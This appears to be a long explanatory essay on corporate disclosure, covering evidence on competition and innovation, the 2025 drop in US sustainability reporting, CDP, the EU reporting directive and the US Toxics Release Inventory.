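Firms have a motive to exaggerate how much disclosure harms them. If their complaints are true, forcing them to publish should reduce what they earn from new products and so discourage them from developing any. Breuer, Leuz and Vanhaverbeke tested this using data from up to 26 European countries between 2000 and 2018 (*Reporting Regulation and Corporate Innovation*, 2019; final version 2025).

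European Union law requires limited-liability companies to publish financial statements, but each country can exempt smaller private firms from much of the duty. The size limits differ, so a mid-sized manufacturer might have to publish its income statement in one country but not in another. The researchers applied every country's limits to the same Europe-wide distribution of firm sizes in each industry, so their measure of the duty reflected the rules rather than the actual sizes of firms in each country. The data on innovation came mainly from a confidential survey, so firms had little reason to adjust their answers with competitors in mind.

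Requiring another 10% of firms in an industry to report was associated with a 5% fall in the share of firms that innovated, for example from 40% to 38%. Profit margins and sales of products that were new to the market also fell. Firms did less development of their own but imitated others no less than before. These results fit the complaint that published accounts let competitors see where the profits are.

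But total spending on innovation in an industry didn't fall. Larger firms spent more, which offset cuts by many smaller ones, and firms that did not have to report benefited from the information that others published. Breuer and colleagues also found that mandatory reporting made it easier for firms to raise money, though not by enough to cancel the harm to the mostly private firms in the study.

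Germany offered a second test because it did not enforce its reporting duty until 2007. The study followed more than 20,000 German firms from 2002 to 2013 and compared local markets by how many of their firms the reform covered. Total spending on innovation fell in Germany too. The decline came largely from small markets with only one or two firms, where one firm's accounts could reveal that the whole market was profitable. A firm with no local rivals may have the most to lose from disclosure, because publication can attract its first competitor.

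The European rules mainly affected smaller firms, since the largest always had to report. It is therefore unclear whether small firms are more vulnerable or were simply the ones facing a new duty. Other evidence on innovation is more favourable to disclosure. *Does Transparency Stifle or Facilitate Innovation?* found more research spending and patenting in countries where outsiders had better information about firms, and after securities-market reforms that increased transparency. With such reforms, however, easier access to finance may well outweigh what firms lose to rivals.

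Firms can even profit when competitors learn about their technology. Boot and Vladimirov (2024), in *Disclosure, Patenting, and Trade Secrecy*, argue that patents on improvements to existing technology help firms cooperate on it, which raises their profits. They present evidence for this, but also find that cooperating firms invest less in disruptive technology.

### Which information competition suppresses

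The effect of competitive pressure depends on the information and on the source of the pressure.

| Information | What changed | Effect on disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Customers' identities | Courts limited moves by staff to rivals | Companies revealed less |
| Earnings forecasts | Courts limited moves by staff to rivals | More forecasts, looking further ahead |
| Earnings forecasts | Import tariffs fell | Fewer forecasts |
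| Social-responsibility reports | Import tariffs fell | Fewer and shorter reports |
| Health-plan accreditation | A county gained one more plan | Share applying fell by 0.75 points |

The evidence that competition reduces disclosure is strongest for facts a competitor can act on, such as a customer's name. Glaeser's results support the same conclusion for proprietary information more broadly. Earnings forecasts respond differently to different shocks, so they are not a simple gauge of what firms fear rivals will learn. For social-responsibility reports, the evidence that competition reduces disclosure is stronger than the evidence about why it does.

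Competition appears to reduce disclosure gradually. In the health-plan figures, which give the best sense of scale, six more plans in a county would lower the share applying for accreditation by about 4.5 percentage points. An effect this gradual does not explain sudden exits. Nearly half of the HMOs that published quality statistics withdrew in 1998, though the average plan's number of competitors per county had barely changed, from 10.1 to 10.3. Poor scores predicted those exits far better than such a small change could.

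## Leaving and selective reporting: company sustainability reports

US companies that publish sustainability reports have about as much freedom as the HMOs that withdrew their quality scores. They can stop in any year, and they decide what each report includes. This freedom leads companies to delay or stop reporting, and to publish thinner, more selective reports.

### How reporting became normal

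Larger companies took up reporting first. By 2020, 92% of S&P 500 companies published a sustainability report, according to G&A Institute's *92% of S&P 500® Companies and 70% of Russell 1000® Companies Published* (2021). In the Russell 1000, the thousand largest listed US companies, the share that reported rose from 34% in 2018 to 70% in 2020 and 94% in 2024, according to later editions of the same research.

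Louis Coppola, the head of the consultancy, told G&A Institute (2025) that companies published sustainability reports "because stakeholders demanded it, not because regulators required it." The pattern resembles unraveling, since a company that doesn't report stands out more once most of its peers do.

Unraveling never extended to most smaller companies, though. In 2024, only 1,739 companies in the Russell 3000, about 58% of the index, published a sustainability report.

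### Exits and late reports in 2025

The number of Russell 3000 companies that published a sustainability report fell by 295, or 17%, to 1,444 in 2025. This was the first drop in the survey's five years, according to Trellis, which published the full-year figures from The Conference Board and its data partner ESGAUGE. NextEra Energy, Charter Communications and Charles Schwab were among the large companies that did not publish a report that year. The drop of 295 is a net figure, so if some companies published their first report in 2025, more than 295 stopped.

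Two other research groups also found a decline. G&A Institute's *G&A Releases 15th Edition of Sustainability Reporting Trend* (2026) reports smaller falls among larger companies. Delmas, Arzumanov and colleagues (2026), in *The State of Corporate Sustainability Disclosure 2026*, tracked about 540 companies that were in the S&P 500 at some point between 2020 and 2024. Their sample includes companies that later left the index, which may explain why they found a larger fall than G&A did.

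| Group of companies | Source | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russell 3000 | The Conference Board | 1,739 reports | 1,444 reports | −17% |
| Smaller half of the Russell 1000 | G&A Institute | 84.5% | 78.2% | −6.3 points |
| S&P 500 | G&A Institute | 97.8% | 93.9% | −3.9 points |
| Current and former S&P 500 members | Delmas and colleagues | – | – | −6.8 points |

G&A changed its method for these two years. Its earlier edition gave a 2024 figure of 90% for the smaller half of the Russell 1000. Comparing that figure with the new one for 2025 makes the decline look nearly twice as large.

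The gap shrank from 399 reports at midyear to 295 by the end of the year, so roughly a quarter of the midyear gap came from reports that were late rather than missing.

Most of the midyear gap among the largest companies came from reports being published late. Orrick notes that nearly two-thirds of the S&P 500 have typically published by the end of June, so the 26% midyear fall amounts to about 85 companies. The full-year estimates in the table imply that only about 20 to 37 large companies stopped reporting. Some of the delays lasted beyond August 21. *Reduced ESG Disclosures Reflect External Operating Environment* (Morrison, 2025) cites a count by the data firm DiversIQ showing that 64 of the S&P 100 had published by that date, compared with at least 83 in each of the previous three years.

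If 20 to 37 of the net exits came from large companies, about 260 or more came from smaller ones. That would mean roughly one in five of the smaller companies that reported in 2024 stopped, compared with fewer than one in ten of the large ones. In mid-2025 The Conference Board described the drop as "not a retreat from ESG, but a strategic recalibration." Once the full-year figures were available, its researcher Andrew Jones told Trellis that "a significant minority has backed away."

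According to Sustainability Online's *Top US companies maintain sustainability reporting despite regulatory and political shifts* (2026), the consultancy Teneo found that 87% of leading US companies that reported in 2025 had reported again in 2026, many of them later in the year than before. The article appeared in September, so some of the other 13% were probably just late.

### Answers to the CDP questionnaire

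Investors and large buyers also request environmental data through CDP, which sends a yearly questionnaire to companies worldwide. More than 18,700 companies answered in 2022, according to CDP Turkey (2022), while more than 29,500 did not. The number of respondents passed 23,000 in 2023, as BusinessGreen's *CDP secures environmental disclosures from a record 23,000 companies* reports, and 24,800 in 2024, according to CDP Turkey (2024). In 2025 it fell by about 11%, to just over 22,100 by CDP's count.

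These totals combine responses to full and shortened questionnaires. CDP introduced a shorter questionnaire for small and medium-sized companies in 2024, and CDP's *From Preparation to Progress* (2026) reports that almost 11,000 companies, about half of all respondents, used it in 2025. The shorter form may also have contributed to the 2024 record. Customers also influence the totals. According to CDP, more than 270 major buyers asked about 45,000 suppliers to respond in 2025. Ignoring a large customer is riskier for a supplier than disappointing a campaign group, so these buyers act as weak gatekeepers.

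CDP's results for 2026 suggest a further fall but do not establish one. CDP listed 1,032 companies as top scorers, which Kommersant's *CDP оценила экологичность бизнеса* (2026) puts at 6% of participants. That implies about 17,000 participants, or between 16,000 and 19,000 allowing for rounding. But Sustainability Online's *Small group of businesses taking the lead on environmental stewardship, says CDP* (2026) gives the 6% as a share of the companies CDP assessed, and CDP may not assess every company that answers.

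The number of companies with top marks for climate, water and forests rose from 27 to 39 over the same year. These results would fit the threshold model, in which the best firms keep publishing while middling ones stop, but they would also fit real improvement or easier marking.

### What companies leave out

Companies can also keep reporting but disclose less. Delmas and colleagues found that the share of companies disclosing their direct (Scope 1) emissions fell from 83% in 2024 to 74% in 2025. The share publishing any report fell by less, which suggests that about 2% of the sample still published a report but dropped this figure. In *Sustainability reports getting fluffier*, Cohn (2026) of Accounting Today describes a broader shift from specific numbers to puffery. Page counts would not reveal this shift, since Teneo found that reports in 2026 averaged 69 pages, about the same as the year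 before.

Companies also tend to report the emissions that are easier to measure. Scope 3 emissions are those from a company's suppliers, customers and other outside activities. In health care, purchased goods and services produce 50% to 70% of these emissions, but only about 40% of companies disclose that category. Nearly half disclose emissions from business travel, which are much simpler to calculate. Delmas and colleagues attribute this to ease of measurement, so it is not clear evidence that companies are hiding bad results. The effect on readers is similar, because a company that reports only business travel still counts as disclosing Scope 3 emissions.

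Outside checks are a partial remedy. G&A found that more companies obtained them in 2025, and its chief executive argues that many of the companies still reporting now disclose more robustly. Delmas and colleagues also found an increase, to 72% of large companies. But 23% of those companies do not say who did the check, which standard they used or what the check covered, so a reader cannot tell whether anyone examined the figures that matter.

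### The Energy Department's greenhouse gas registry

Readers can rarely compare a sustainability report with what the company left out. Researchers could do this for an older scheme, a voluntary registry of cuts in greenhouse gas emissions that the US Energy Department set up under a 1992 law. Kim and Lyon (2011), in *Strategic environmental disclosure*, compared the cuts that electric utilities reported with their actual emissions.

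The researchers could make this comparison because utilities also had to file detailed records of their fuel use with a federal regulator. A power plant's carbon dioxide emissions depend largely on the amount and type of fuel it burns, so the researchers could estimate emissions for utilities that did and did not join the registry. An early version of the study covered eight years of registry reports, according to Grist's *Some disturbing findings on the U.S. DOE’s voluntary climate registry program*.

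Participants as a group reported reductions while their total emissions rose. Emissions from non-participants fell. According to Grist, emissions increased for about 60% of participants. Lyon summed up the result for Norris, in *Power Plants Dirtier Than Claimed*: "The company will tell you the good stuff and not the bad stuff."

A registry that accepts individual projects lets each company choose which part of its emissions to show, so a company can report selectively without making a false statement. Suppose a utility upgrades one plant, which cuts its annual carbon dioxide emissions by 200,000 tons, and runs its other plants harder, which adds 500,000. The utility can truthfully register a cut of 200,000 tons although its total has risen by 300,000.

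Participation had no significant effect on how a utility's carbon intensity changed. Participants' emissions may therefore have risen because they generated more electricity, not because their plants became dirtier. This weakens the result as evidence of bad environmental conduct but not as evidence of selective reporting, because readers of the registry saw reductions whatever the cause of the rise.

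Politics explains participation better than competition does. Participants tended to be large utilities under strong regulatory pressure, while pressure from environmental groups made a utility less likely to take part. Many US utilities were also local monopolies with regulated prices, so they had few competitors to hide information from. Evidently, companies will report selectively even without competitive pressure if the rules allow it and a good record might please a regulator.

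The government later tried to tighten the rules. President George W. Bush wanted the registry to be rigorous enough to support tradable credits for early emission cuts, according to Lewis (2025) in *CEI Comments on DOE Proposal to Rescind Voluntary Greenhouse Gas Reporting Regulations*. The Department of Energy issued new rules in 2006, but in 2025 it proposed to rescind the requirements for reporting, certification and independent verification. Lewis supported the proposal on behalf of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, which campaigns against climate regulation.

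The early CDP questionnaires had a similar weakness. *Voluntary disclosures of emissions by US firms* (Stanny, 2013) examines the answers of S&P 500 companies from 2006 to 2008. More companies answered each year, but many did not state how much they emitted or how they calculated it. Stanny considers this consistent with companies disclosing only enough to avoid criticism.

### What European companies plan to do once released

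The European Union has created a test of whether companies keep reporting when they no longer have to. Its Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive required large companies to publish detailed sustainability statements, but in February 2026 the EU raised the size thresholds. The law firm Ropes & Gray estimated that the change would exempt 90% of the companies covered, according to ESG Dive (2026).

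The most cited evidence on how companies released from the directive will respond is a survey of 403 senior managers by osapiens (2026), which found that 90% of those companies intended to maintain or expand their reporting. Only 24% of the respondents' companies were due to fall outside the directive, so the 90% is a share of about 97 companies. Osapiens sells sustainability reporting software and so has a commercial interest in the result. Its respondents included people such as heads of sustainability, whose jobs depend partly on reporting, and it surveyed them before the EU had formally adopted the change.

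The survey's choice of companies is a bigger limitation than its small sample. Every respondent worked for a company with at least 1,000 employees. The change released about 90% of companies under the directive but only 24% of those in the survey, so the survey largely missed the smaller companies that make up most of the released group. In the United States, it was smaller companies that stopped reporting.

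The stated intention still looks plausible for large companies, judging by what US companies did. Teneo's 87% is close to the survey's 90%, even though no federal law required US companies to publish those reports. Only about four in five smaller US companies continued publishing them.

The survey's findings on budgets suggest a greater risk that companies will cut back their sustainability reports than that they will stop publishing them. Of the respondents, 84.5% expected weaker regulatory scrutiny to eventually reduce the staff and money available for sustainability reporting. A company that intends to keep reporting can do so and still publish much less.

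Companies had little time to change the reports they published in 2026, so the reports due in 2027 will give the first good evidence of what companies do once released from the directive. Companies still covered by it are a useful comparison group. According to thinkPARALLAX's *8 midyear sustainability trends* (2026), the consultancy EY reviewed 196 of their second-year statements and found that outsiders had checked all but three. If released companies drop the outside check or the less flattering sections while covered companies keep them, the legal duty was probably the reason companies included them.

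### Governments can withdraw mandates

A mandate stops individual companies from opting out of disclosure, but a government can release all of them by repealing it. The United States has weakened its federal climate disclosure rules, while some states have moved toward stricter ones.

The Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program required thousands of industrial facilities to measure their emissions and report them to the Environmental Protection Agency. Tomar (2023) found that facilities cut their emissions by 7.9% after the data became public, apparently because managers could compare their plants with others. In September 2025 the agency proposed ending this requirement for most industries. Without such data, outsiders would find it harder to check voluntary claims the way Kim and Lyon checked the registry.

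Mandatory reporting also lets companies compare themselves with more of their peers. A company that looked average among voluntary disclosers might look better or worse once everyone had to report. Grewal's *How Voluntary Disclosers Respond to Mandatory Reporting* studied companies that had already published their emissions before a regulation required it. These companies cut their emissions after the mandate took effect, and the change in a company's ranking predicted how much it cut.

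The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted a climate disclosure rule in March 2024. It suspended the rule within weeks because of legal challenges and stopped defending it in court a year later, so companies never had to comply. By September 2026, G&A's chairman was describing the SEC's climate rules as abandoned. The SEC has not dropped the subject entirely. In early 2026, G&A reported that the agency had opened a consultation on climate-related disclosure.

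California passed two laws in 2023 that apply to large companies doing business in the state, including those based elsewhere. One requires them to publish their emissions, with a first deadline of August 2026. The other requires reports on climate-related financial risk, but in November 2025 a federal appeals court blocked enforcement while it considered a challenge. Other states are preparing similar laws, and G&Institute's *Sustainability Grows Up* (2026) mentions a proposal in New Jersey. A company that stops voluntary reporting may therefore soon have to report again under state law, so it has a reason to keep collecting the data even in a year when it publishes nothing.

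### How much of the decline competition explains

The evidence that competition caused the 2025 decline is weak. The best support comes from the tariff study by Ryou and colleagues, in which companies published fewer and shorter social-responsibility reports after import competition increased. But the United States raised tariffs sharply in 2025, which should have eased import competition and, if the effect works in both directions, increased reporting.

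People who track the reports rarely mention competitors as a cause. Jones pointed to lawsuits over environmental claims, fewer questions from investors, and doubts about whether reporting is worth its cost. Delmas and colleagues consider politics the most plausible cause. These are informed judgements rather than tests, and a company that fears its competitors may not admit it to a researcher, so the changes companies made to their reporting are better evidence.

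Teneo found that only 32% of companies issued a press release with their sustainability report in 2026, down from 62% the year before. Only 4% of report titles still use the term "ESG". Competitors can still find and read the reports on company websites, but both changes make the reports less conspicuous to politicians and campaigners. Separate diversity reports have also nearly disappeared, and Morrison cites a count of six among S&P 500 companies in 2025.

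Emissions figures support the same conclusion, at least for heavy industry. Many large plants already had to report their emissions to the government, which published the data, so a competitor would learn little more from a company's own total.

Cost and weak investor demand best explain why small companies were more likely than large ones to stop reporting. Political pressure alone would probably have hit the best-known companies hardest, but most of those published late rather than stopping. Fear of lawsuits could explain why reports lost specific numbers, since a vague sentence is harder to challenge in court than a figure. Fear of giving rivals useful information would also make reports vaguer, so competition remains a serious candidate for this part of the decline. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need to know whether companies removed figures that rivals could use,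 such as energy consumption at a particular plant, or claims that a court could test, such as progress towards a target.

Competition may also have reduced disclosure through politics. The European Commission defended its cuts to the reporting directive partly as a way to make European companies more competitive. That argument concerns the burden of reporting more than what rivals learn from it, but if lawmakers accept it, a single vote can end disclosure for thousands of companies.

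A decline that began for political reasons could continue without them. When 99% of large companies report, investors have good reason to suspect the remaining 1%. If companies with nothing to hide go silent to avoid a political fight, silence becomes weaker evidence of bad news, and the next company loses less by going silent too. The 2026 figures show no such cascade among large companies so far. Smaller companies are more exposed because fewer than half of the Russell 3000 published a report in 2025, so a company that stops joins the majority.

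## A legal duty with fixed data fields: the US Toxics Release Inventory

A US factory that handles large amounts of a listed toxic chemical must report its releases by law, even if investors lose interest or competitors stop disclosing. The duty has covered every year since 1987. Few people expected much from it at first. Graham and Miller (2001), in *Disclosure of Toxic Releases in the United States*, describe it as a last-minute addition to a law about chemical emergencies. Neither the EPA nor most environmental groups took much interest, because publishing figures seemed weak compared with pollution limits backed by strict penalties.

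### What facilities must report

The duty comes from a section of the U.S. Code titled *Toxic chemical release forms*. It originally covered manufacturers with at least 10 full-time employees, and the EPA later extended it to other industries. A facility must file a form for a chemical if it manufactured or processed more than 25,000 pounds of the chemical during the year, or used more than 10,000 pounds in some other way. Mixing a solvent into paint counts as processing, while cleaning metal parts with it counts as other use. These thresholds depend on how much of the chemical a facility handles, not on how much it releases.

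As well as its releases to air, water and land, the facility must state for each chemical:

- how it uses the chemical
- the largest amount on site at any time that year, as a range
- how it treats or disposes of each stream of waste, and how well the treatment works

A senior manager signs a statement that the report is accurate and complete, but the law does not require facilities to measure anything new. They may use data they already collect or make "reasonable estimates", which lowers the cost of compliance but makes the figures harder to trust.

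The list of chemicals has more than doubled from its original 300 or so. Anyone may petition the EPA to add one, and the agency must respond within 180 days. If a state governor petitions, the chemical joins the list automatically after 180 days unless the agency starts a rulemaking or explains why the chemical doesn't qualify. Congress can also add chemicals, as it did in 2019 with some of the long-lasting industrial compounds called PFAS.

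Critics object to the cost. *Toxics Release Inventory* (Logomasini, 2010), a critique from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, cites estimates that run to nearly $1 billion a year. Electric utilities report on about 30 chemicals and file a separate form for each one at each plant.

### One form for every facility

Suppose a plant releases 200,000 pounds of a solvent each year, while two competitors nearby release 300,000 and 500,000. If only the first plant publishes its figure, the local newspaper can name only that plant as a polluter. If all three must publish, readers can see that the first plant releases the least. The legal duty removes the disadvantage of disclosing alone, though disclosure still has drawbacks for the plant.

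Rivals might still use the figures to draw conclusions about a firm's costs and efficiency, as Bui (2005) notes in *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*. But when all of them must report, each firm also learns about its rivals. The federal form also leaves out how much of the chemical the plant used during the year, which rivals would probably value more.

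If a plant filed a form for toluene last year and files none this year, anyone can see the gap in the public database. Because each destination has its own field, readers can also see shifts that a single total would hide. Graham and Miller report that land disposal of metals rose by 185 million pounds between 1995 and 1998. EPA officials saw that shipments of metals to recyclers had fallen by almost as much (169 million pounds). They contacted some of the facilities with the largest shipments for disposal and learned that a major recycler had raised its prices. In a voluntary report, a company could have left out recycling that year.

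### The 33/50 Program

The EPA's voluntary 33/50 Program relied on these compulsory forms to track the 17 chemicals that companies had pledged to cut. Persuasion made a large difference to who joined. According to Resources, 60% of the companies invited first were taking part at one point, compared with less than 15% of the roughly 6,000 that the agency approached later and with less effort.

Participants cut their releases of the 17 chemicals by 51% and non-participants by 38%, according to the EPA's final count (reported in Hoang, McGuire and Prakash, *Is there Life after Death?*, 2016). Researchers have disagreed ever since about whether the programme caused any of this difference.

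The programme began in 1991 but measured its cuts against 1988, which made it look more effective than it was. Releases of the target chemicals had already fallen by 16% between 1988 and 1990, almost half of the 33% cut that the EPA wanted by 1992. They fell by another 21% in 1991, to about 34% below the baseline, which met the target a year early. This acceleration is the best evidence for the programme, because releases of other chemicals in the inventory, which had been falling faster than those of the target chemicals before 1991, fell by only 8% that year.

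Companies that had not joined also began cutting the target chemicals faster. They may have been copying cleaner methods that participants had developed, in which case comparing the two groups understates what the programme achieved. But if something else was driving down these chemicals everywhere, the faster cuts are weak evidence of the programme's effect.

Madhu Khanna and Lisa Damon published an early favourable evaluation of the EPA's voluntary 33/50 Program in 1999. They estimated that joining reduced chemical companies' releases of the target chemicals by about 28% between 1991 and 1993, after accounting for differences between companies that joined and those that did not.

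In 2006 Shanti Gamper-Rabindran pointed out that such estimates included two chemicals, of the 17, that the Clean Air Act was already forcing companies to phase out because they damage the ozone layer. These were carbon tetrachloride and 1,1,1-trichloroethane. Once Gamper-Rabindran excluded them and weighted the others by their danger to health, the programme no longer appeared to have reduced emissions in several major industries, including chemicals.

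Martina Vidovic and Neha Khanna reached a similar conclusion in 2007 from company-level data covering the whole programme. Their later study, *Re-evaluating the success of the EPA's 33/50 program*, looked at individual facilities, because adding up a company's plants can bias the results. Releases fell between 1991 and 1995, but a facility's participation did not cause the fall. However, all the facilities in the sample belonged to companies that had joined, so the comparison would miss some of the effect if a company's pledge also led it to clean up plants that were not formally taking part.

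Hoang and colleagues are much more positive. They followed about 20,000 facilities until 2013 and weighted releases by toxicity. They estimate that participation reduced releases of the target chemicals by as much as 66% during the programme and by a further 20% to 30% afterwards. They also found cuts of up to 60% after 1995 in chemicals the programme had never covered. They attribute these cuts to lasting changes in how companies worked. But such large effects on other chemicals, up to 18 years after the programme ended, could also mean that the companies that joined would have cleaned up anyway.

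Their data on working practices also suggest that the programme's influence faded. Participants adopted more practices that prevent waste, such as changes to production processes, than other companies did, but the gap shrank over time. Hoang and colleagues also cite research that found participants filed fewer patents after 1995. The evaluations provide weak support for a large effect, and the strongest objection is that another law was already removing two of the target chemicals.

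These studies all depended on the compulsory forms. If the EPA had relied on participants to report their own progress, it would have had no figures from the roughly 6,800 companies that declined to join, and no reliable baseline from before the programme began. The 33/50 Program ended in 1995, but its former participants still had to report, so Hoang and colleagues could follow them for another 18 years.

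### Falling below the threshold

A factory that files no form for a chemical may still be using it. Suppose a plant uses 10,400 pounds of a cleaning solvent one year and releases 2,000 of them. The next year it uses 9,900 pounds and releases 1,900. It no longer has to file, so its reported releases fall to zero even though its actual releases fell by only 5%.

Readers cannot distinguish a plant that has eliminated a chemical from one that has dropped just below the reporting threshold, so both look clean. In the disclosure models of Dye and of Jung and Kwon, this kind of doubt protects firms that stay silent.

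Massachusetts collects data that help to separate them. State law requires factories to report how much of a chemical they use as well as how much they release, and the form has an optional question about why a plant has stopped reporting. The economist Lori Snyder (later Lori Bennear) analysed the answers in a paper for a workshop whose proceedings appear in EPA's *Corporate Environmental Behavior and the Effectiveness of Government Interventions* (2004). Between 1990 and 1999, facilities reported a chemical one year and not the next in 3,758 cases, and they explained 1,271 of these.

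| Reason for no longer reporting | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Use fell below the threshold but continued | 66% |
| Did not use the chemical that year | 8% |
| Replaced it with another chemical | 7% |
| Eliminated it without a replacement | 5% |
| Decline in business | 2% |
| Other, often because the state had removed the chemical from its list | 12% |

Two-thirds of the plants that answered were therefore still using the chemical. In *What do we really know?*, Bennear (2008) estimated that up to 40% of the decline in reported releases in Massachusetts could be an artefact of the thresholds. When Bennear sorted facilities into four groups by releases, the thresholds could also put them in the wrong group up to 45% of the time.

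The 40% is an upper limit because it is based on the assumption that a plant that drops below the threshold indefinitely releases as much as it last reported, even though it is using less of the chemical. The analysis also relies on predicted reasons for the two-thirds of cases in which facilities gave none.

Plants that had been close to the threshold were more likely to have stopped reporting because they fell below it. Deliberate avoidance would produce this pattern, but it doesn't prove that companies were avoiding the rules, because plants near a threshold also cross it more often by chance. Either way, readers lose those plants' reports, and a lower threshold helps. In 2001 the EPA cut the threshold for lead from 25,000 pounds to 100, and it now receives more forms for lead than for any other chemical.

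### How accurate the figures are

Factories calculate their own releases, and the government checks few of these figures. Bui describes quality surveys that covered only about 50 plants. Some factories never file, though the releases they leave out may be small. Brehm and Hamilton (1996) studied an enforcement drive in Minnesota that uncovered many such factories and found that they tended to be small polluters, so adding them barely changed the totals.

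Factories that do file can make larger errors. Scott de Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared reported air emissions with readings from EPA pollution monitors. The readings did not always show the large drops that factories reported.

They also looked for signs of invented or careless numbers using Benford's law. In many large sets of figures that span several orders of magnitude, about 30% of the numbers start with a 1 and fewer than 5% start with a 9. The expected share for a first digit d is:

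log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

People who make up numbers or guess at round ones tend to produce a pattern different from the expected one. The monitor readings for lead and nitric acid followed the expected pattern, but the plants' own figures did not. De Marchi and Hamilton concluded that plants were not accurately estimating their emissions of these two heavily regulated chemicals.

Zahren, Iverson and colleagues (2014), in *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved*, later applied the same test to lead and found that the figures had become more accurate. *Validating self-reported Toxic Release Inventory data using Benford's Law* (2024) examined 7,684 sites across many chemicals and found no sign of widespread errors or manipulation.

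That result is weaker than it sounds, because Benford's law still holds when every number changes by the same proportion. If every factory reported half of its true emissions, the first digits would still fit the law. The test can detect invented figures but would miss an industry that consistently used estimates that were too low.

Monitors can catch such errors. ProPublica investigated temporary air monitoring at 20 plants, according to the legal research blog beSpacific. At a steel industry plant near Pittsburgh, monitors measured a potent carcinogen at more than 30 times the estimated level. At a chemical plant in Louisiana, they measured another toxic chemical at 156 times the estimate.

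Companies sometimes overstate their releases. One parent company wrongly told the EPA that four of its facilities had released tens of thousands of pounds of lead into the air. ProPublica began investigating apparent pollution by a Fortune 500 company before learning that the company's figures were false. The reporters had specific figures to check because the data was public and named each facility, whereas a vague statement about responsible chemical use would have given them nothing specific to check.

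### When a company claims secrecy

The law has an exception for trade secrets, but it is narrow. Under the U.S. Code's *Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know* (2017), a company may withhold the specific identity of a chemical and give its general class instead. It must still report how much it released. It must also give the EPA the chemical's real name and justify the claim when it files, by showing that:

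- it has kept the information confidential
- no other law requires it to disclose the information
- disclosure would probably cause substantial harm to its competitive position
- competitors could not readily discover the chemical by analysing the product

Members of the public can ask the EPA to review a company's trade secret claim, and a company that makes a frivolous claim risks a $25,000 fine. Under these rules, a company must defend its argument that disclosure would help competitors, which outsiders could not otherwise test. Companies rarely make trade secret claims in the inventory.

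Companies claim secrecy much more often in FracFocus than in the Toxics Release Inventory. FracFocus is an online registry where oil and gas companies list the chemicals they inject into wells to fracture rock. It began in 2011 as a voluntary scheme, and many states later required companies to use it. Kate Konschnik and Archana Dayalu (2016) analysed more than 96,000 FracFocus forms filed between 2011 and 2015. Companies had withheld the identity of 16.5% of the ingredients, a higher rate than earlier reviews had found.

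The need to justify each claim in advance probably explains part of this difference, but the two systems also cover different information. A list of fracking ingredients is close to a recipe for the supplier's product, while many chemicals in the toxics inventory are common solvents and metals that competitors would expect a company to use. Even under identical rules, companies would probably claim secrecy more often for fracking fluid.

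### How the government relaxed the rules and restored them

Regulators can weaken a disclosure mandate without repealing it. In December 2006 the EPA let more facilities use a short form, which names a chemical but gives no quantities. Until then, a facility could generally use the form only for chemicals with no more than 500 pounds of waste a year. The EPA raised that limit to 5,000 pounds, as long as the facility released no more than 2,000 pounds of the waste.

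*Stolen Inventory*, by the campaign group Environmental Working Group, estimated that the change would let California companies handle almost 600,000 pounds of toxic chemicals a year "without telling the public". That phrase overstates the loss, since the short form still showed that a plant had the chemical. But readers could no longer tell whether the plant's releases were rising or falling. Congress restored the old limits in 2009.

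The law makes it harder for the EPA to reduce how often companies report. The agency must first consider how people have used the data and whether they could get the same information elsewhere. It must also notify Congress, then wait at least 12 months before starting to write the rule. It must review any change every five years. None of these conditions applied when the EPA expanded use of the short form, so the law protected the content of reports less than their frequency.

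The inventory remains in force, and more than 21,000 facilities report to it, according to ProPublica. The EPA could not abolish it by changing its own rules, as it proposed to do with most greenhouse gas reporting, because Congress wrote the duty to report into the statute.

The recent trend in total releases depends heavily on metal mining. EPA's *TRI National Analysis 2017* (2019) shows that total releases fell by 7% between 2007 and 2017, but by 37% when metal mining is excluded. Anyone can make this adjustment because each form identifies the facility and its industry.

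### Whether disclosure or other laws cut pollution

Reported releases fell by 46% between 1988 and 1999, and supporters credited disclosure. The fall helped to spread the idea of disclosure, and 34 states had adopted broader disclosure laws for toxic chemicals by 2003. But nobody tracked toxic releases nationally before 1987, so researchers cannot compare pollution before and after the inventory began.

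Bui studied oil refineries, whose technology is stable and well understood. Refineries that spent more on controlling ordinary air pollution, such as sulphur and nitrogen oxides, also released less toxic pollution. That link should be weak if disclosure alone drove the cuts. Releases were also lower in states with their own goals for cutting toxics. Bui concluded that much of the decline was a by-product of conventional regulation, and found no significant share-price reaction that would have pushed oil companies to act.

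Bui and Helgeson (2007), in *Disclosure as a Regulatory Instrument for the Environment*, studied manufacturers of printed circuit boards. The manufacturers' reported releases fell by more than 96% between 1988 and 2003. Some of the dirtiest plants closed, but the industry also became cleaner, with releases per board falling from 0.03 pounds to 0.004.

Air pollution law explains part of the improvement. Counties that fail national air quality standards face stricter controls, and Bui and Helgeson estimate that toxic releases there would have been more than twice as high without this status. They also credit the Clean Water Act, because water releases of the chemicals it regulates fell by almost 100%. But water releases of other chemicals fell by 97%, so the act's direct effect is less clear, unless the same equipment removed both kinds.

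Releases fell further in states that set reduction goals, even though most of those states had no penalty for missing them. Bui and Helgeson suggest that companies feared stricter rules if they ignored the goals. If they are right, disclosure mattered largely because regulators could use it to see where to act.

The industry was also reporting under competitive pressure. Four of the world's ten largest circuit-board makers were American in 2000, and none were by 2003. American companies still had to file their pollution figures as long as their plants stayed open and above the reporting thresholds. Under a voluntary program, a struggling company might have stopped publishing them to save money.

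### Who turns the raw data into information

A list of pounds released is hard for residents to use because a small amount of a very poisonous chemical can be more dangerous than a large amount of a mild one, and a release in a city reaches more people than the same release in open country. Hyunhoe Bae, Peter Wilcoxen and David Popp found in 2008 that states that analysed the figures and explained them to the public had lower health risks from toxic releases, and that distributing the raw data had less effect.

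States that explain pollution data may also regulate polluters more strictly, so this comparison does not prove that the explanations reduced the risk. It does fit Bui's view that the figures work mainly through people with the skill to interpret them and the power to respond.

Campaigners can also process the data. In 1998 the advocacy group Environmental Defense launched Scorecard, a website that cost about $450,000 to create. Visitors entered a zip code to see nearby sources of pollution, what scientists knew about each chemical and how local factories compared. Graham and Miller note that such comparisons had previously taken reporters or campaigners months. Scorecard was possible because every factory reported the same fields in the same units, so one program could read all the forms.

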